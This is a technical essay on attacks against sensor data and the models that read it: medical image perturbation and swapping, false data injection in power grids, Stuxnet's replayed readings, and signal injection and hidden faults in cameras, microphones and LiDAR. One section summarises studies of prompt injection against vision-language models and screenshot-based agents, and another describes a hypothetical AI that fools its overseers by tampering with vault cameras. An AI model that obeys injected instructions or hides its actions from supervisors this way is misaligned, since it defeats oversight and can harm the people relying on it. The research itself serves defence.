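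Some editing methods preserve identity less well. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (2026) reports that image generators often distort parts of a chest X-ray that should stay the same. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) gives examples in which adding fluid on the lungs also changed the patient's apparent age or race. An identity check might catch such edits, and a small perturbation avoids that risk.

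### Borderline cases and later audits

Finlayson and colleagues showed that small perturbations could mislead three medical classifiers, and described who might want to use them. In one example, a dermatologist earns a fee for every procedure, but an insurer requires a model to confirm from a photograph that surgery is necessary. The dermatologist therefore adds faint noise to pictures of borderline lesions. Because specialists disagree about such lesions, a reviewer who looks at the picture later can't say with confidence that the model was wrong, and the dermatologist can blame any doubtful result on the model.

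In another example, a company runs a drug trial in which a model measures tumours on chest scans. The company perturbs the scans to get a favourable result, and can still publish them because readers will see nothing odd. An insurer might perturb mildly positive retinal photographs so that a model approves fewer operations. All these examples are hypothetical.

A small change can also be a disadvantage if someone later audits the image. Gilmer and colleagues consider a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A teller who looks at the picture will see the true amount, so the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would with an ordinary forgery, where the false amount is visible. They make a similar point about a number plate designed to confuse a traffic camera. If the camera misreads it, the wrong driver may receive the fine and contest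 it, and a person will then look at the photograph. These cases differ from the skin lesion because anybody can read a cheque or a number plate correctly.

Keeping the change small helps against a human eye or a comparison of anatomy, but not against a record of the exact pixels. Finlayson and colleagues propose that imaging devices store a hash of every picture, a short code computed from the file that almost certainly changes if any pixel does. A change of one grey level would then be as easy to detect as a completely different scan.

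### When is a small change the sensible choice?

An attacker who can write any pixels has a reason to keep the change small if three conditions hold. The data must be checked, by a person or against a record, because otherwise the attacker could submit anything. The attacker must need the rest of the image to stay genuine, because otherwise they could submit a real picture of something else. The model must make the decision alone, because a small perturbation leaves the true content visible to anyone who looks at the image.

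All three conditions are hard to satisfy together because a person who checks the data can often correct the decision too. They can all be met only when the check can't undo the result. For example, the checker might verify only whose scan it is, look at the scan after the attacker has been paid, or face a case so close that either answer seems reasonable.

| Case | Who or what checks the data | Must the rest stay genuine? | Does the model decide alone? | Reason to keep the change small |
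|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen phone | Nobody | No | Yes | None |
| Illegal boxing stream | Viewers, who want the attack to succeed | Yes | Yes | Weak: visible changes work |
| Altered cheque | A bank teller, later | Yes | Only at first | Weak: the teller sees the true amount |
| Scan that a radiologist also reads | The radiologist | Yes | No | Weak, unless the radiologist defers to the model |
| Borderline skin lesion sent to an insurer | An identity check, perhaps a reviewer | Yes | In effect | Strong |
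| Drug-trial scans published later | Outside readers | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Advertisement and visual ad-blocker | The person browsing | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong |

Even in the last three cases, the attacker benefits from a change that is hard to notice, whether or not it stays below a particular ε. In the drug trial, a realistic fabricated finding might work as well as a small change if outside readers had no earlier scans to compare. Slightly darkening the edge of a borderline lesion might be as hard to challenge as adding faint noise to the whole image.

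### Images that strangers supply to AI models and agents

When the critique was made, most image models returned a label from a fixed list. Vision-language models take an image and a written request and answer in words. AI agents built on these models use screenshots to operate a browser, computer or phone. Both regularly process images from people the user has never met, such as advertisements, product reviews and scans from outside clinics.

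A stranger who posts a picture to attack a model chose that picture, so there may be no original it has to resemble. The attacker also usually wants the model to say or do something specific, which no fixed label describes. This attack fits Gilmer and colleagues' category of non-suspicious input better than either kind of perturbation.

An attacker can exploit these models through prompt injection, placing instructions in the data that the model follows instead of the user's request. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images of cancers from 18 patients, with text telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The text appeared in the written request, in the image itself or in the preceding image. Overall, GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 22% to 89%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 57%. The attacks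 required no access to the models' parameters.

Clusmann and colleagues also tried making the text in the images hard to see. Low-contrast text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Switching from conspicuous to low-contrast text lowered the miss rate from 58% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus. Opus had a miss rate of 35% with no attack, so the low-contrast text apparently had no effect on it.

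Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, found a similar pattern in surgical video. They showed four models ten clips of bleeding, with and without added text saying that there was none. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised the bleeding every time without the text, 57% of the time with a conspicuous overlay, and 90% of the time when the text imitated the device information on a surgical display. The model they call GPT-o4-mini-high scored 80% without the text and 50% with either version. These tests were small and the models have since been superseded, but the results suggest that hiding the text can make the attack much less effective or make no difference, depending on the model.

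An attacker can put a message to an agent in plain view without arousing suspicion. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) placed misleading text where strangers' reviews, comments and posts normally appear in phone apps. Across 1,111 altered screenshots, five models took the attacker's chosen action 23% to 30% of the time. How realistic a screenshot looked was almost uncorrelated with the attack's success (−0.03). An attacker could therefore make the text look more natural without making the attack less effective, and a defender could not stop these attacks by filtering out images that look fake.

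*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) excludes pixel-level perturbations from its threat model. The attacker instead controls a pop-up on a web page, which might ask the user to sign in again or confirm that they are human. The harmful destination appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot. The attacker knows how the defence works, though not its parameters, and can revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds. These attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

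Attackers still have good reason to keep changes small when they target agents. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) limited how far each pixel could change and altered only one region of the screen, such as a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. When an agent took a screenshot, the altered region could make the agent carry out the attacker's commands. All three conditions for keeping the change small hold here: people see the picture, it has to look ordinary for them to keep or share it, and the agent acts without asking anyone. A hijacked agent could also share the post and so spread the attack.

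However, this attack requires the model's gradients. The change must also survive resizing and not disturb the separate software that marks buttons and text on the screen. In *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), optimised patches succeeded in 84.5% of 600 cases by one measure, but in only 20.3% when the attack had to take effect on the computer itself. The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because the agents, tasks and definitions of success differ.

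Small pixel changes can also help an attacker get past automatic detectors. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, WAInjectBench, in which some detectors recognised explicit instructions and visible perturbations but largely missed imperceptible ones. The detectors also largely missed attacks without explicit instructions, so an attacker without access to the model's gradients could try an ordinary-looking notice instead.

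## What changes when the sensor data are replaced altogether?

An attacker who can substitute a whole recording is less likely to be caught by detectors of altered images, because the substitute can be a genuine recording of something else. To compare this with a small perturbation, let s be the state of the world, such as one patient's chest on a particular morning, and let g(s) be the data that the sensor produces in that state when no one has tampered with it. The correct answer, y(s), is a fact about the patient. The model f receives only the data, so its answer is f(g(s)).

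With a small perturbation, the model receives g(s) + d, where d is too small to change the correct answer, y(s), so a better model could still give that answer. With a replacement, the model receives g(s′), an accurate reading of some other state s′, such as a different patient's chest. The answer y(s′) is then correct for the data but may be wrong for the patient being examined. More training would not help, because the model would receive exactly the same input if s′ were real, and it can't give two different answers to the same input.

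### Why a better model could resist small perturbations

Some evidence suggests that a better model could resist small perturbations. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart images of different categories are in four standard collections. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images from different categories differed by at least 54 grey levels in at least one colour value, whereas an attacker is usually limited to changing each value by at most 8 levels. In all four collections, the gap was at least three times the usual limit, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

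They also proved that if all categories are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns an image to the category with the nearest possible member. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 grey levels.

The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would require knowledge of every possible image in each category, and the best published models perform far worse. The maximum norm also makes it easy for two photographs to count as far apart, since a large difference in a single colour value is enough. People would also disagree with such a classifier about some attacked images, because even a change within the usual limit can alter what an image seems to show.

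### When accuracy helps the attacker

Suppose a patient with lung disease wants a false all-clear and replaces their chest film with a healthy person's. The swap works whenever the model recognises the replacement as healthy, so it works 99% of the time against a model that recognises 99% of healthy films, and 90% of the time against a worse model that recognises only 90% of them.

Making the model better at spotting disease doesn't prevent this attack, because no diseased film reaches the model. If a developer cuts the share of diseased films that the model misses from 30% to 1%, an honest patient's risk of a false all-clear falls by a factor of thirty, but a patient who swaps the film still has a 99% chance of getting one. The swap is now more useful to the dishonest patient, who would almost certainly be diagnosed correctly without it.

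Unlike the test set attack, which relies on the model's mistakes, swapping films relies on the model working properly. The attacker can also do better than 99% by choosing a film that the model has already cleared.

Defences against small pixel changes don't address the replacement of sensor data. A robustness certificate would guarantee only that small changes to the substituted image wouldn't alter the model's all-clear result. A robust model would foil the swap more often than an ordinary one, but only because it misclassifies more unaltered images.

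The same applies to a fabricated finding if it is realistic enough. A scan with a perfectly realistic added tumour is what the scanner would have produced if the patient had that tumour, so s′ is the same patient with the tumour. If the editing leaves traces that no scanner would produce, the data are not an accurate reading of any state, and a detector can look for those traces.

### The limit when two states look identical

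*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates how well any classifier can do against a given attacker. In the simplest case, a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the attacker can make both states produce identical data. A classifier that always gives the same answer on those data, whether "sick" or "healthy", is wrong half the time. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a classifier that answers "sick" with probability p has an error rate of ½(1 − p) + ½p, which is ½ whatever p is.

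The argument makes no assumption about how the rule works, so more training data, a larger model or a secret design can't improve the result.

Usually the attacker can make only some cases look alike. For two equally likely classes, such as sick and healthy patients, Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − C). C is the share of cases left over after pairing as many sick cases as possible with healthy cases that the attacker could make identical to them. For example, if 100 sick and 100 healthy patients yield at most 30 such pairs, 140 of the 200 patients are left over, so C = 0.7 and the lowest possible error rate is 15%. This matches a direct count, since any rule gets at most one patient right in each pair and so makes at least 30 errors in 200.

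Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar bound for any attack that can be written as a list of permitted swaps. Small perturbations and wholesale replacement differ only in which swaps are permitted. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, they can make two images identical only when the images differ by at most 16 levels at every pixel, by moving each image halfway. No two CIFAR-10 training images from different categories are that close, so C is 1 and the lowest possible error rate on them is zero. If the attacker can substitute any film for any other, every sick case can be swapped with a healthy one, so C is 0 and no classifier can do better than guessing. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of bound to more than two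 classes and to other measures of error, such as the loss used in training.

Bhagoji and colleagues also compared the bound with what training achieved in practice, using pairs of categories and the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped working once the attacker's limit passed 1.5, well below the limit at which the two categories would become indistinguishable. Much of the remaining weakness to small perturbations therefore lies in the training methods, and research could reduce it, but research on classifiers can't reduce the error that wholesale replacement causes.

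The figure of one half depends on equal odds and on an attacker who is always present. If 5% of patients are sick and all of them swap films, always diagnosing "healthy" is wrong only 5% of the time, though it misses every sick patient. If only one sick patient in a hundred swaps films, a healthy film is still good evidence of health. A hospital can also avoid the limit by using information from outside the film, such as an earlier scan, a second sensor or a digital signature from the X-ray machine.

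### Controlling some of the sensors

Many systems compare readings from several sensors, and an attacker may control only some of them. Power grids are the best-studied example. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about the grid, so it estimates the grid's state from meter readings and checks whether they are consistent. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker could change the estimate with false readings that pass this check.

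In their model, the readings are

z = Hx + e

Here x is a list of n unknown state quantities (it no longer stands for an image), z is a list of m meter readings, and e is the meters' ordinary error. H is a table of fixed numbers that gives the effect of each unknown on each meter. The control centre uses least squares to find the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual's Euclidean size exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

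The attacker picks any change c to the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. Because the least-squares estimate is linear, it moves by exactly c, to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before, so if the original readings passed the check, the altered ones pass too. The altered readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what honest meters would report if the state really were x + c. They are therefore a replacement g(s′) in the earlier sense. The attacker doesn't need to know the true state of the grid, only H.

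For example, three thermometers measure the temperature of one room. The temperature is the only unknown, and H is a column of three ones because each thermometer should show that temperature. If all three are equally reliable, the best estimate is their average. The attacker tries adding 2 degrees to one, two or all three readings.

| Thermometers raised by 2° | Readings | Estimate | Size of residual |
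|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.14 |
| One | 22.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 20.7 | 1.76 |
| Two | 22.1, 21.9, 20.0 | 21.3 | 1.64 |
| All three | 22.1, 21.9, 22.0 | 22.0 | 0.14 |

A threshold of 0.5 would detect an attack that raises the readings of one or two of the three thermometers. When two are raised, however, the unaltered thermometer looks faulty. Raising all three goes undetected because the readings agree with one another exactly as well as before.

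An attacker needs all three thermometers because all three measure the same thing. A power grid has many more meters, but each responds to only a few of the unknowns. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on standard test grids. The largest had 300 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), 299 unknowns and 1,122 meters. An attacker who could choose which meters to corrupt needed only four, because one unknown affected only four meters. To put a chosen error into any given unknown, the attacker needed at most 27 meters, if errors in the other unknowns didn't matter.

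An attacker who can't choose which meters to control has a harder task. With a random 30% of the meters in the 300-bus grid, the attack was possible about 60% of the time. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that any m − n + 1 meters are enough, which is 824 for this grid and 3 for the thermometers.

The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker has to know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and alter readings before the control centre uses them. The proof covers a simplified linear model of the grid, whereas the full power flow equations are non-linear. An attacker who physically interferes with sensors may not be able to set exact values. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) therefore distinguishes attackers who can only disturb a reading from those who can make it match a chosen signal.

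*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) states that an attack is undetectable if some normal operating condition would have produced the same output. It also shows that a monitor does better if it follows the readings over time instead of checking each round separately. In the thermometer example, a sudden jump of 2 degrees passes the residual check, but a monitor with a model of how fast the room can warm up would detect it. The attacker would have to raise the readings gradually, at a rate the heating could plausibly produce.

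### How many corrupted sensors can a system recover from?

A system that detects an attack may still be unable to determine the true state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that the true state can be recovered despite false readings only if the attacker has corrupted fewer than half the sensors. A system with three or four sensors can therefore recover from at most one corrupted sensor, and a system with five from at most two.

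For example, suppose four thermometers in a room read 20, 20, 22 and 22 degrees, and an attacker may have corrupted up to two of them. Either the room is at 20 degrees and the attacker raised the last two readings, or it is at 22 degrees and the attacker lowered the first two. Both explanations fit the data, so the system again cannot tell the two states apart. If a fifth thermometer read 20, a room temperature of 22 degrees would require three corrupted sensors, so the system could rule it out.

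An observer can recover the system's state when an attacker may have corrupted up to q sensors if and only if any two different states eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If 2q or fewer sensors distinguish two states, the attacker can corrupt half of them to match one state while the rest match the other, so the observer can't tell which state is real. Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all systems can tolerate corruption of just under half their sensors, the maximum possible, if the observer collects readings over enough time steps.

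This result has several conditions:

- The system changes over time according to linear equations that the observer knows.
- The sensors have no ordinary noise.
- The attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

The false readings can be any size and follow any pattern. The observer looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain all the data. This search is generally very hard to compute, so Fawzi and colleagues also proposed a faster method that may correct fewer errors.

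The limit for a real system can be far below half. Because one unknown in the 300-bus grid affected only four meters, the control centre could be sure of recovering from at most one corrupted meter out of 1,122 using a single round of readings. "Almost all systems" refers to systems whose coefficients could be any numbers. Most entries in a grid's table H are zero, because meters don't respond to distant parts of the network, so the grid may be one of the exceptions.

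The limit of one half also holds when measurements are noisy. *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (2014) studies a system that must answer a yes-or-no question from several noisy measurements, against an attacker who knows the true answer and every measurement. If the attacker can alter half the measurements or more, the rule with the best worst-case performance ignores all of them and relies on what was known beforehand. *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, by Mo and Sinopoli, finds the same threshold for estimating a single number.

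These rules guard against the worst possible attacker, and few operators would ignore all their sensors because somebody might control half of them. The results are also stated in terms of the number of corrupted sensors, but an attacker is more likely to care about the number of break-ins required. If three cameras send their pictures over one network link, a single attack on the link may corrupt all three. A designer who relies on a majority of sensors should therefore ask how many separate attacks would corrupt half of them.

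### Replayed recordings

Constructing false readings that fit together requires a good model of the system. An attacker without one can record genuine readings during normal operation and play them back later, which only requires the ability to read, store and write data. The recorded readings pass every check on whether the sensors agree, and they change over time as the real system does.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes a version that attacked the controllers protecting the centrifuges from excessive gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The plant's own control program kept running on the recorded values, and the operators' screens and automatic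 alarms also showed normal conditions. A short loop was enough because sensor values change little from one minute to the next when a plant is running steadily.

A recording can't react to anything new, so an operator can test for one by making a small change at a random moment and checking whether the sensors respond. In the room with three thermometers, someone could briefly turn up the heating. If the attacker is replaying yesterday's temperatures, the readings won't rise. Pasqualetti and colleagues call this active monitoring, but they proved that it does not help against the strongest attackers. If the attacker instead adds 2 degrees to the live readings, the thermometers still show the effect of the heating. In a linear system, an attack that was undetectable without the test signal remains undetectable with it, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

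Replay can also get past the identity checks that Finlayson and colleagues considered for insurers. A patient who submits their own healthy film from three years ago passes a comparison of anatomy, because the anatomy is theirs. A hash of the original file would also match. To catch the replay, the insurer would have to notice that the film was an exact duplicate or have reliable evidence of when the machine took it. Similarly, a patient could convincingly replace a bad week of glucose readings with a normal week of their own.

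### When the AI system does the tampering

In all these cases, the attacker is an outsider or a dishonest user, but an AI system under human supervision could also tamper with the sensors its supervisors rely on. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. People judge its plans by what the vault's cameras would show. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe, so training on those scores doesn't favour protecting the diamond. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but a more capable system might deceive those too. The report proposes getting the missing information from the AI itself, whose internal calculations may represent the fact that the diamond has gone. Training the AI to report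 that fact is difficult because people can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, an AI that reports what happened gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

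## How much control does an attack on the sensor give?

Stuxnet could replace a plant's readings with any values. An attacker who can only aim light, sound or radio waves at a sensor usually has much less control, and may only be able to spoil the data.

An attacker can make a sensor give misleading readings by changing the scene, by injecting a signal that changes the measurement, or by planting a fault inside the sensor before installation and activating the fault later.

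Whether an attack changes the scene or the measurement can depend on what the sensor is meant to measure. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen count infrared light shone into an ordinary camera as an attack on the measurement, because the camera should record only visible light. They exclude false echoes sent to a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, because a false echo competes with the true one through the scanner's normal channel. The distinction hardly matters to a car's passengers, since in both cases the road is unchanged and the data about it are wrong.

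### How a stray signal becomes a reading

Giechaskiel and colleagues divide the path of an injected signal into two stages. In the first, the signal enters the circuit through the wire between the sensor and its electronics, which acts as a weak, unintended antenna for radio waves. Short wires respond best to very high frequencies, often far above those the sensor measures. An attacker twice as far away needs four times the power to get the same effect.

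In the second stage, a converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and turns each sample into a number. Filters are meant to remove oscillations too fast for the sensor but only weaken them, and two imperfections can turn the remaining oscillations into a slow, believable signal.

One imperfection is that an amplifier's output isn't exactly proportional to its input. It also contains a small term that depends on the square of the input:

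output = a₁v + a₂v² + …

If the injected signal is v = A sin(ωt), the squared term equals a₂A²/2 − (a₂A²/2) cos(2ωt). The first part doesn't oscillate, so it shifts the reading by a constant amount. If the attacker slowly varies the amplitude A, the shift varies with it.

The other imperfection is aliasing. Suppose a converter takes 10 samples a second of a signal that oscillates 10.1 times a second. Each sample falls slightly later in the wave's cycle, so the samples trace out a wave that oscillates only 0.1 times a second. The samples would be the same if the signal really oscillated that slowly.

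Giechaskiel and colleagues tested six converters, covering all the major types, and all six turned injected signals into slowly changing readings. Three of them required careful tuning of the signal to keep a fast oscillation from dominating the output. The researchers wired the signal source directly to the converters, which avoids the difficulty of injecting a signal from a distance.

Besides radio waves, attackers can use sound or lasers. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how sound can shake the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor and how a laser can move a microphone's membrane. In the studies it reviews, lasers injected voice commands from up to 25 metres away and sound disturbed motion sensors from up to 7.7 metres. Many radio-wave attacks worked only within about 10 centimetres.

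### Three grades of control

A converter's output differs slightly from the true voltage even when nobody is attacking it. Rounding alone can cause an error of up to

Q = (V_max − V_min) / 2^(N+1)

where N is the number of bits in each reading. For a 10-bit converter that covers 0 to 5 volts, Q is about 2.4 millivolts. Giechaskiel and colleagues add an allowance for random noise, then define three grades of attack:

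- Existential injection: the attacker can disturb the readings by more than rounding and noise would explain, but may have no say in the result.
- Selective injection: the attacker can add one particular waveform, w(t), so that the output follows s(t) + w(t), where s(t) is the true signal.
- Universal injection: the attacker can add any waveform the converter is able to represent.

The noise allowance depends on a number ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5, the allowance is the level that noise stays below 75% of the time. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, the allowance is 1.15 millivolts and the total tolerance is about 3.6 millivolts. An attacker has disturbed the sensor if the error reaches that tolerance in more than 75% of samples.

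Injected waveforms add to the true signal, which limits even an attacker who can inject any waveform. An attacker can make a thermometer read 5 degrees too high by adding 5 degrees. To make it always read 25 degrees, they have to add 25 − s(t), where s(t) is the true temperature, so they need to know that temperature at every moment. Giechaskiel and colleagues note that an attacker might learn it by watching the sensor's output or by using an identical sensor nearby. Without such knowledge, an attacker with universal injection can add a false event to a genuine recording, but can replace the whole recording only if the true signal is negligible, such as the sound in a silent room.

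Merely disturbing a sensor also differs greatly from making a small perturbation in the usual sense. In the earlier linear example, random changes were far less effective than computed ones. An attacker who can only add noise therefore needs a lot of it, and a person looking at the data is likely to notice.

Giechaskiel and colleagues also tried the three grades on a smartphone microphone, feeding the signal in through the headphone socket. Disturbing the recording was easiest. Injecting a pure tone was less precise because the circuit distorted it. Even so, injected speech woke the phone's voice assistant at all 26 signal frequencies they tried, and the phone carried out the full command at 23 of them, or 25 with a stronger signal. Speech recognition has to cope with poor recordings, so it accepted distorted commands. How much control an attacker needs therefore depends partly on how much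 distortion the software behind the sensor tolerates.

### Cameras and road signs

The three grades describe a single waveform, so they apply only by analogy to cameras, whose frames contain millions of values. Most signal injection against cameras is closest to disturbance. A bright laser drives the pixels it hits to their maximum, which erases the scene but doesn't let the attacker choose what replaces it. According to Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, this has worked from more than 10 metres away, although keeping a laser on a distant target usually requires a fixed installation.

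Sound can blur the picture from a camera that has a stabiliser. It makes the stabiliser's motion sensors register shaking that isn't happening, and the camera moves to compensate. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that combines this blur with a printed patch. Object detection works normally when the patch is in view and fails only when the sound is also present. The attacker has poor control over the blur, but needs the sound only to trigger the failure.

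Other attacks with light give the attacker more choice over the false content. Researchers have used lasers to make a camera-based system misread traffic lights, and infrared light to create false detections. These attacks are harder at close range, because a nearby object covers many pixels and has detailed features that survive some distortion. They are also prone to aiming errors. To get a specific wrong answer despite these problems, researchers often use a computer to search for the physical signal that misleads a model most. This resembles searching for a small perturbation, except that the attacker adjusts a few properties of a beam or a sound instead of every pixel.

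An attacker who puts a printed patch or sticker on a road sign has full control over the pattern but almost none over how the car sees it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that patches can nevertheless make detectors misread signs, miss objects, or place them in the wrong position. Fooling a detector doesn't necessarily make the car break a traffic rule. In their analysis, a misread sign matters only if the car has no map data recording the sign and the situation on the road makes the mistake consequential. Most demonstrations use stop signs, where the danger is obvious, and researchers have studied other signs much less.

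### LiDAR

A LiDAR combines its distance measurements into a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, called a point cloud. An attacker can send pulses that imitate echoes and make the LiDAR report points where nothing exists. An attacker can also make a real object's points disappear by interfering with the LiDAR while it sweeps across the object.

Attacks that inject points and attacks that remove them have both become more powerful. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers injected 140 points in 2020, up to 4,200 in a later laser attack, and 16,000 with electromagnetic interference. The laser attack caused false detections 51% to 98% of the time on two older detectors. Sato and colleagues showed that clearing a sector 20 degrees wide can remove every point belonging to a vehicle.

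An attacker needs less control to remove points from the sensor data than to add them, because faking a convincing object requires putting points in the right places, while removing points requires only enough disturbance in the right direction. Removal can still produce an equally specific false result, such as a missing car.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues review the practical limits of LiDAR attacks. The attacker has to keep aiming at a moving scanner and can usually affect only part of its view. It is difficult to fake a convincing object less than 5 metres from a modern scanner, because a real object at that distance would return a dense set of points. Fog, heavy rain and snow weaken the attack as well as the scanner. Newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, so a false echo is less likely to be accepted, although researchers have found attacks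 on some of these too.

### Faults built into the sensor

A hidden fault removes many of these limits. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies small malicious changes to a sensor's analogue circuits, which someone in the supply chain might make during design, manufacture or repair. The sensor behaves normally until it receives a particular physical signal, such as a sound or a flash of light. It may then stop working, report one fixed value, or follow a changing signal that the attacker sends.

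Researchers added faults that respond to a trigger to 14 sensors, including microphones, thermometers, and light, pressure and tilt sensors. The trigger activated the faults in 82% to 100% of trials. Before activation, the readings were more than 97% similar to those of an unmodified sensor. One family of designs, with added circuits that check for the trigger, never activated by accident in the tests.

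In the study, hidden faults gave an attacker more control over sensors than ordinary signal injection did. A direct attack shifted a thermometer's readings by −2.2 to +5.6 °C, and the hidden fault widened that range to −11.6 to +27.1 °C. The distance from which an attacker could jam a microphone rose from 0.5 to 5.1 metres. A tilt sensor that had resisted the direct attack gave readings up to 159 degrees wrong with the fault. Some faults also kept the false value in place after the trigger ended, so the attacker didn't have to keep transmitting.

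These were mostly prototypes on separate circuit boards, although the researchers built one compact version, for a microphone. The faults changed drift, noise and response time by less than 5%, but they were less well hidden in power use, which differed from the original's by 16.5% in one modified tilt sensor.

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) installed a dormant program inside a LiDAR. A light signal activated the program, which could then add or delete points before the LiDAR sent out its data. The signal carried only a code, so it didn't have to imitate an object, and it worked after bouncing off walls and ceilings. They activated the program from up to about 90 metres away, and on a car passing at about 56 kilometres an hour.

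A separate detector, trained to find people in LiDAR data, detected the program's false person in 77% of the frames in the longer of two recordings. The false points were about as densely packed as the points from real people in the scene, so a simple check on density would not have revealed them.

The evidence has gaps. Hallyburton and Pajic used custom research firmware, developed with help from the manufacturer's engineers, rather than exploiting a weakness in the production supply chain. They report that every activation trial eventually succeeded, but do not give a success rate for individual attempts. Outdoors, the program sometimes activated by mistake, which they attribute to sunlight.

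The table places the main attacks by how much the attacker can choose. The grades for cameras and LiDAR are analogies.

| Attack | What the attacker can choose | Nearest grade | Nearest kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser that blinds a camera | When and roughly where data are lost | Disturbance | None: the evidence disappears |
| Sound that blurs a camera | When the picture blurs | Disturbance | None, unless combined with a patch |
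| LiDAR points removed | Which direction goes blank | Disturbance | Fabricated finding (an object erased) |
| LiDAR points injected | The shape and position of an object, within limits | One chosen signal | Fabricated finding (an object added) |
| Speech injected into a microphone | Almost any words | Any signal | Wholesale replacement if the room is quiet |
| Hidden fault that fixes a reading | One value, set in advance | One chosen signal | Wholesale replacement by a constant |
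| Hidden fault that follows the attacker's signal | A changing reading | Up to any signal | Wholesale replacement on a simple sensor |
| Hidden program in a LiDAR | Objects to add or erase, set in advance | One of several chosen signals | Fabricated finding; wholesale replacement in principle |

Sticker attacks don't appear in the table because the sensor's reading of a sticker is accurate.

### When does a false reading change what a vehicle does?

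A driving system uses sensor data to detect objects, track them from frame to frame, predict where they will go, and plan the car's own path. An error in the data may disappear or grow at any of these stages.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw the path from an attack to its physical consequences as an error-propagation graph. Each point in the graph is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. An arrow between two points means that the first leads to the second if a certain condition is met. The conditions depend on properties such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, whether the error lasts from frame to frame, and how close the false object appears to the car.

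Their main worked example is a LiDAR attack that creates a ghost vehicle to make a car brake. In the direct route, the detector reports a vehicle immediately ahead and the planner brakes hard. This requires the ghost to appear very close to the car, where injected points are least convincing, so the route is possible in principle but often impractical.

The longer route starts with a ghost at medium range that appears to move:

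1. The detector reports the ghost in most frames, though perhaps not in all of them.
2. The tracker links these detections into one continuous object and fills in the missing frames.
3. The prediction stage extends the object's path into the future and finds that it will cross the car's path.
4. The planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

For example, a ghost 30 metres away that seems to approach at 15 metres a second would reach the car in two seconds. The planner has to react, even though the attacker never placed anything close to the car.

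A tracker that tolerates gaps makes a ghost easier to sustain, because the attack doesn't have to succeed in every frame. Suppose the attacker succeeds in each frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of ten successes in a row, or one second for a scanner that makes ten sweeps a second, is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Tolerating gaps also makes it harder to hide a real vehicle, because the tracker keeps tracking it through a few missed frames.

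Both routes also assume that the car gives LiDAR data more weight than camera data when it combines the two. Few researchers have tested that assumption. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, only 4 had been tested on a system that combines sensors.

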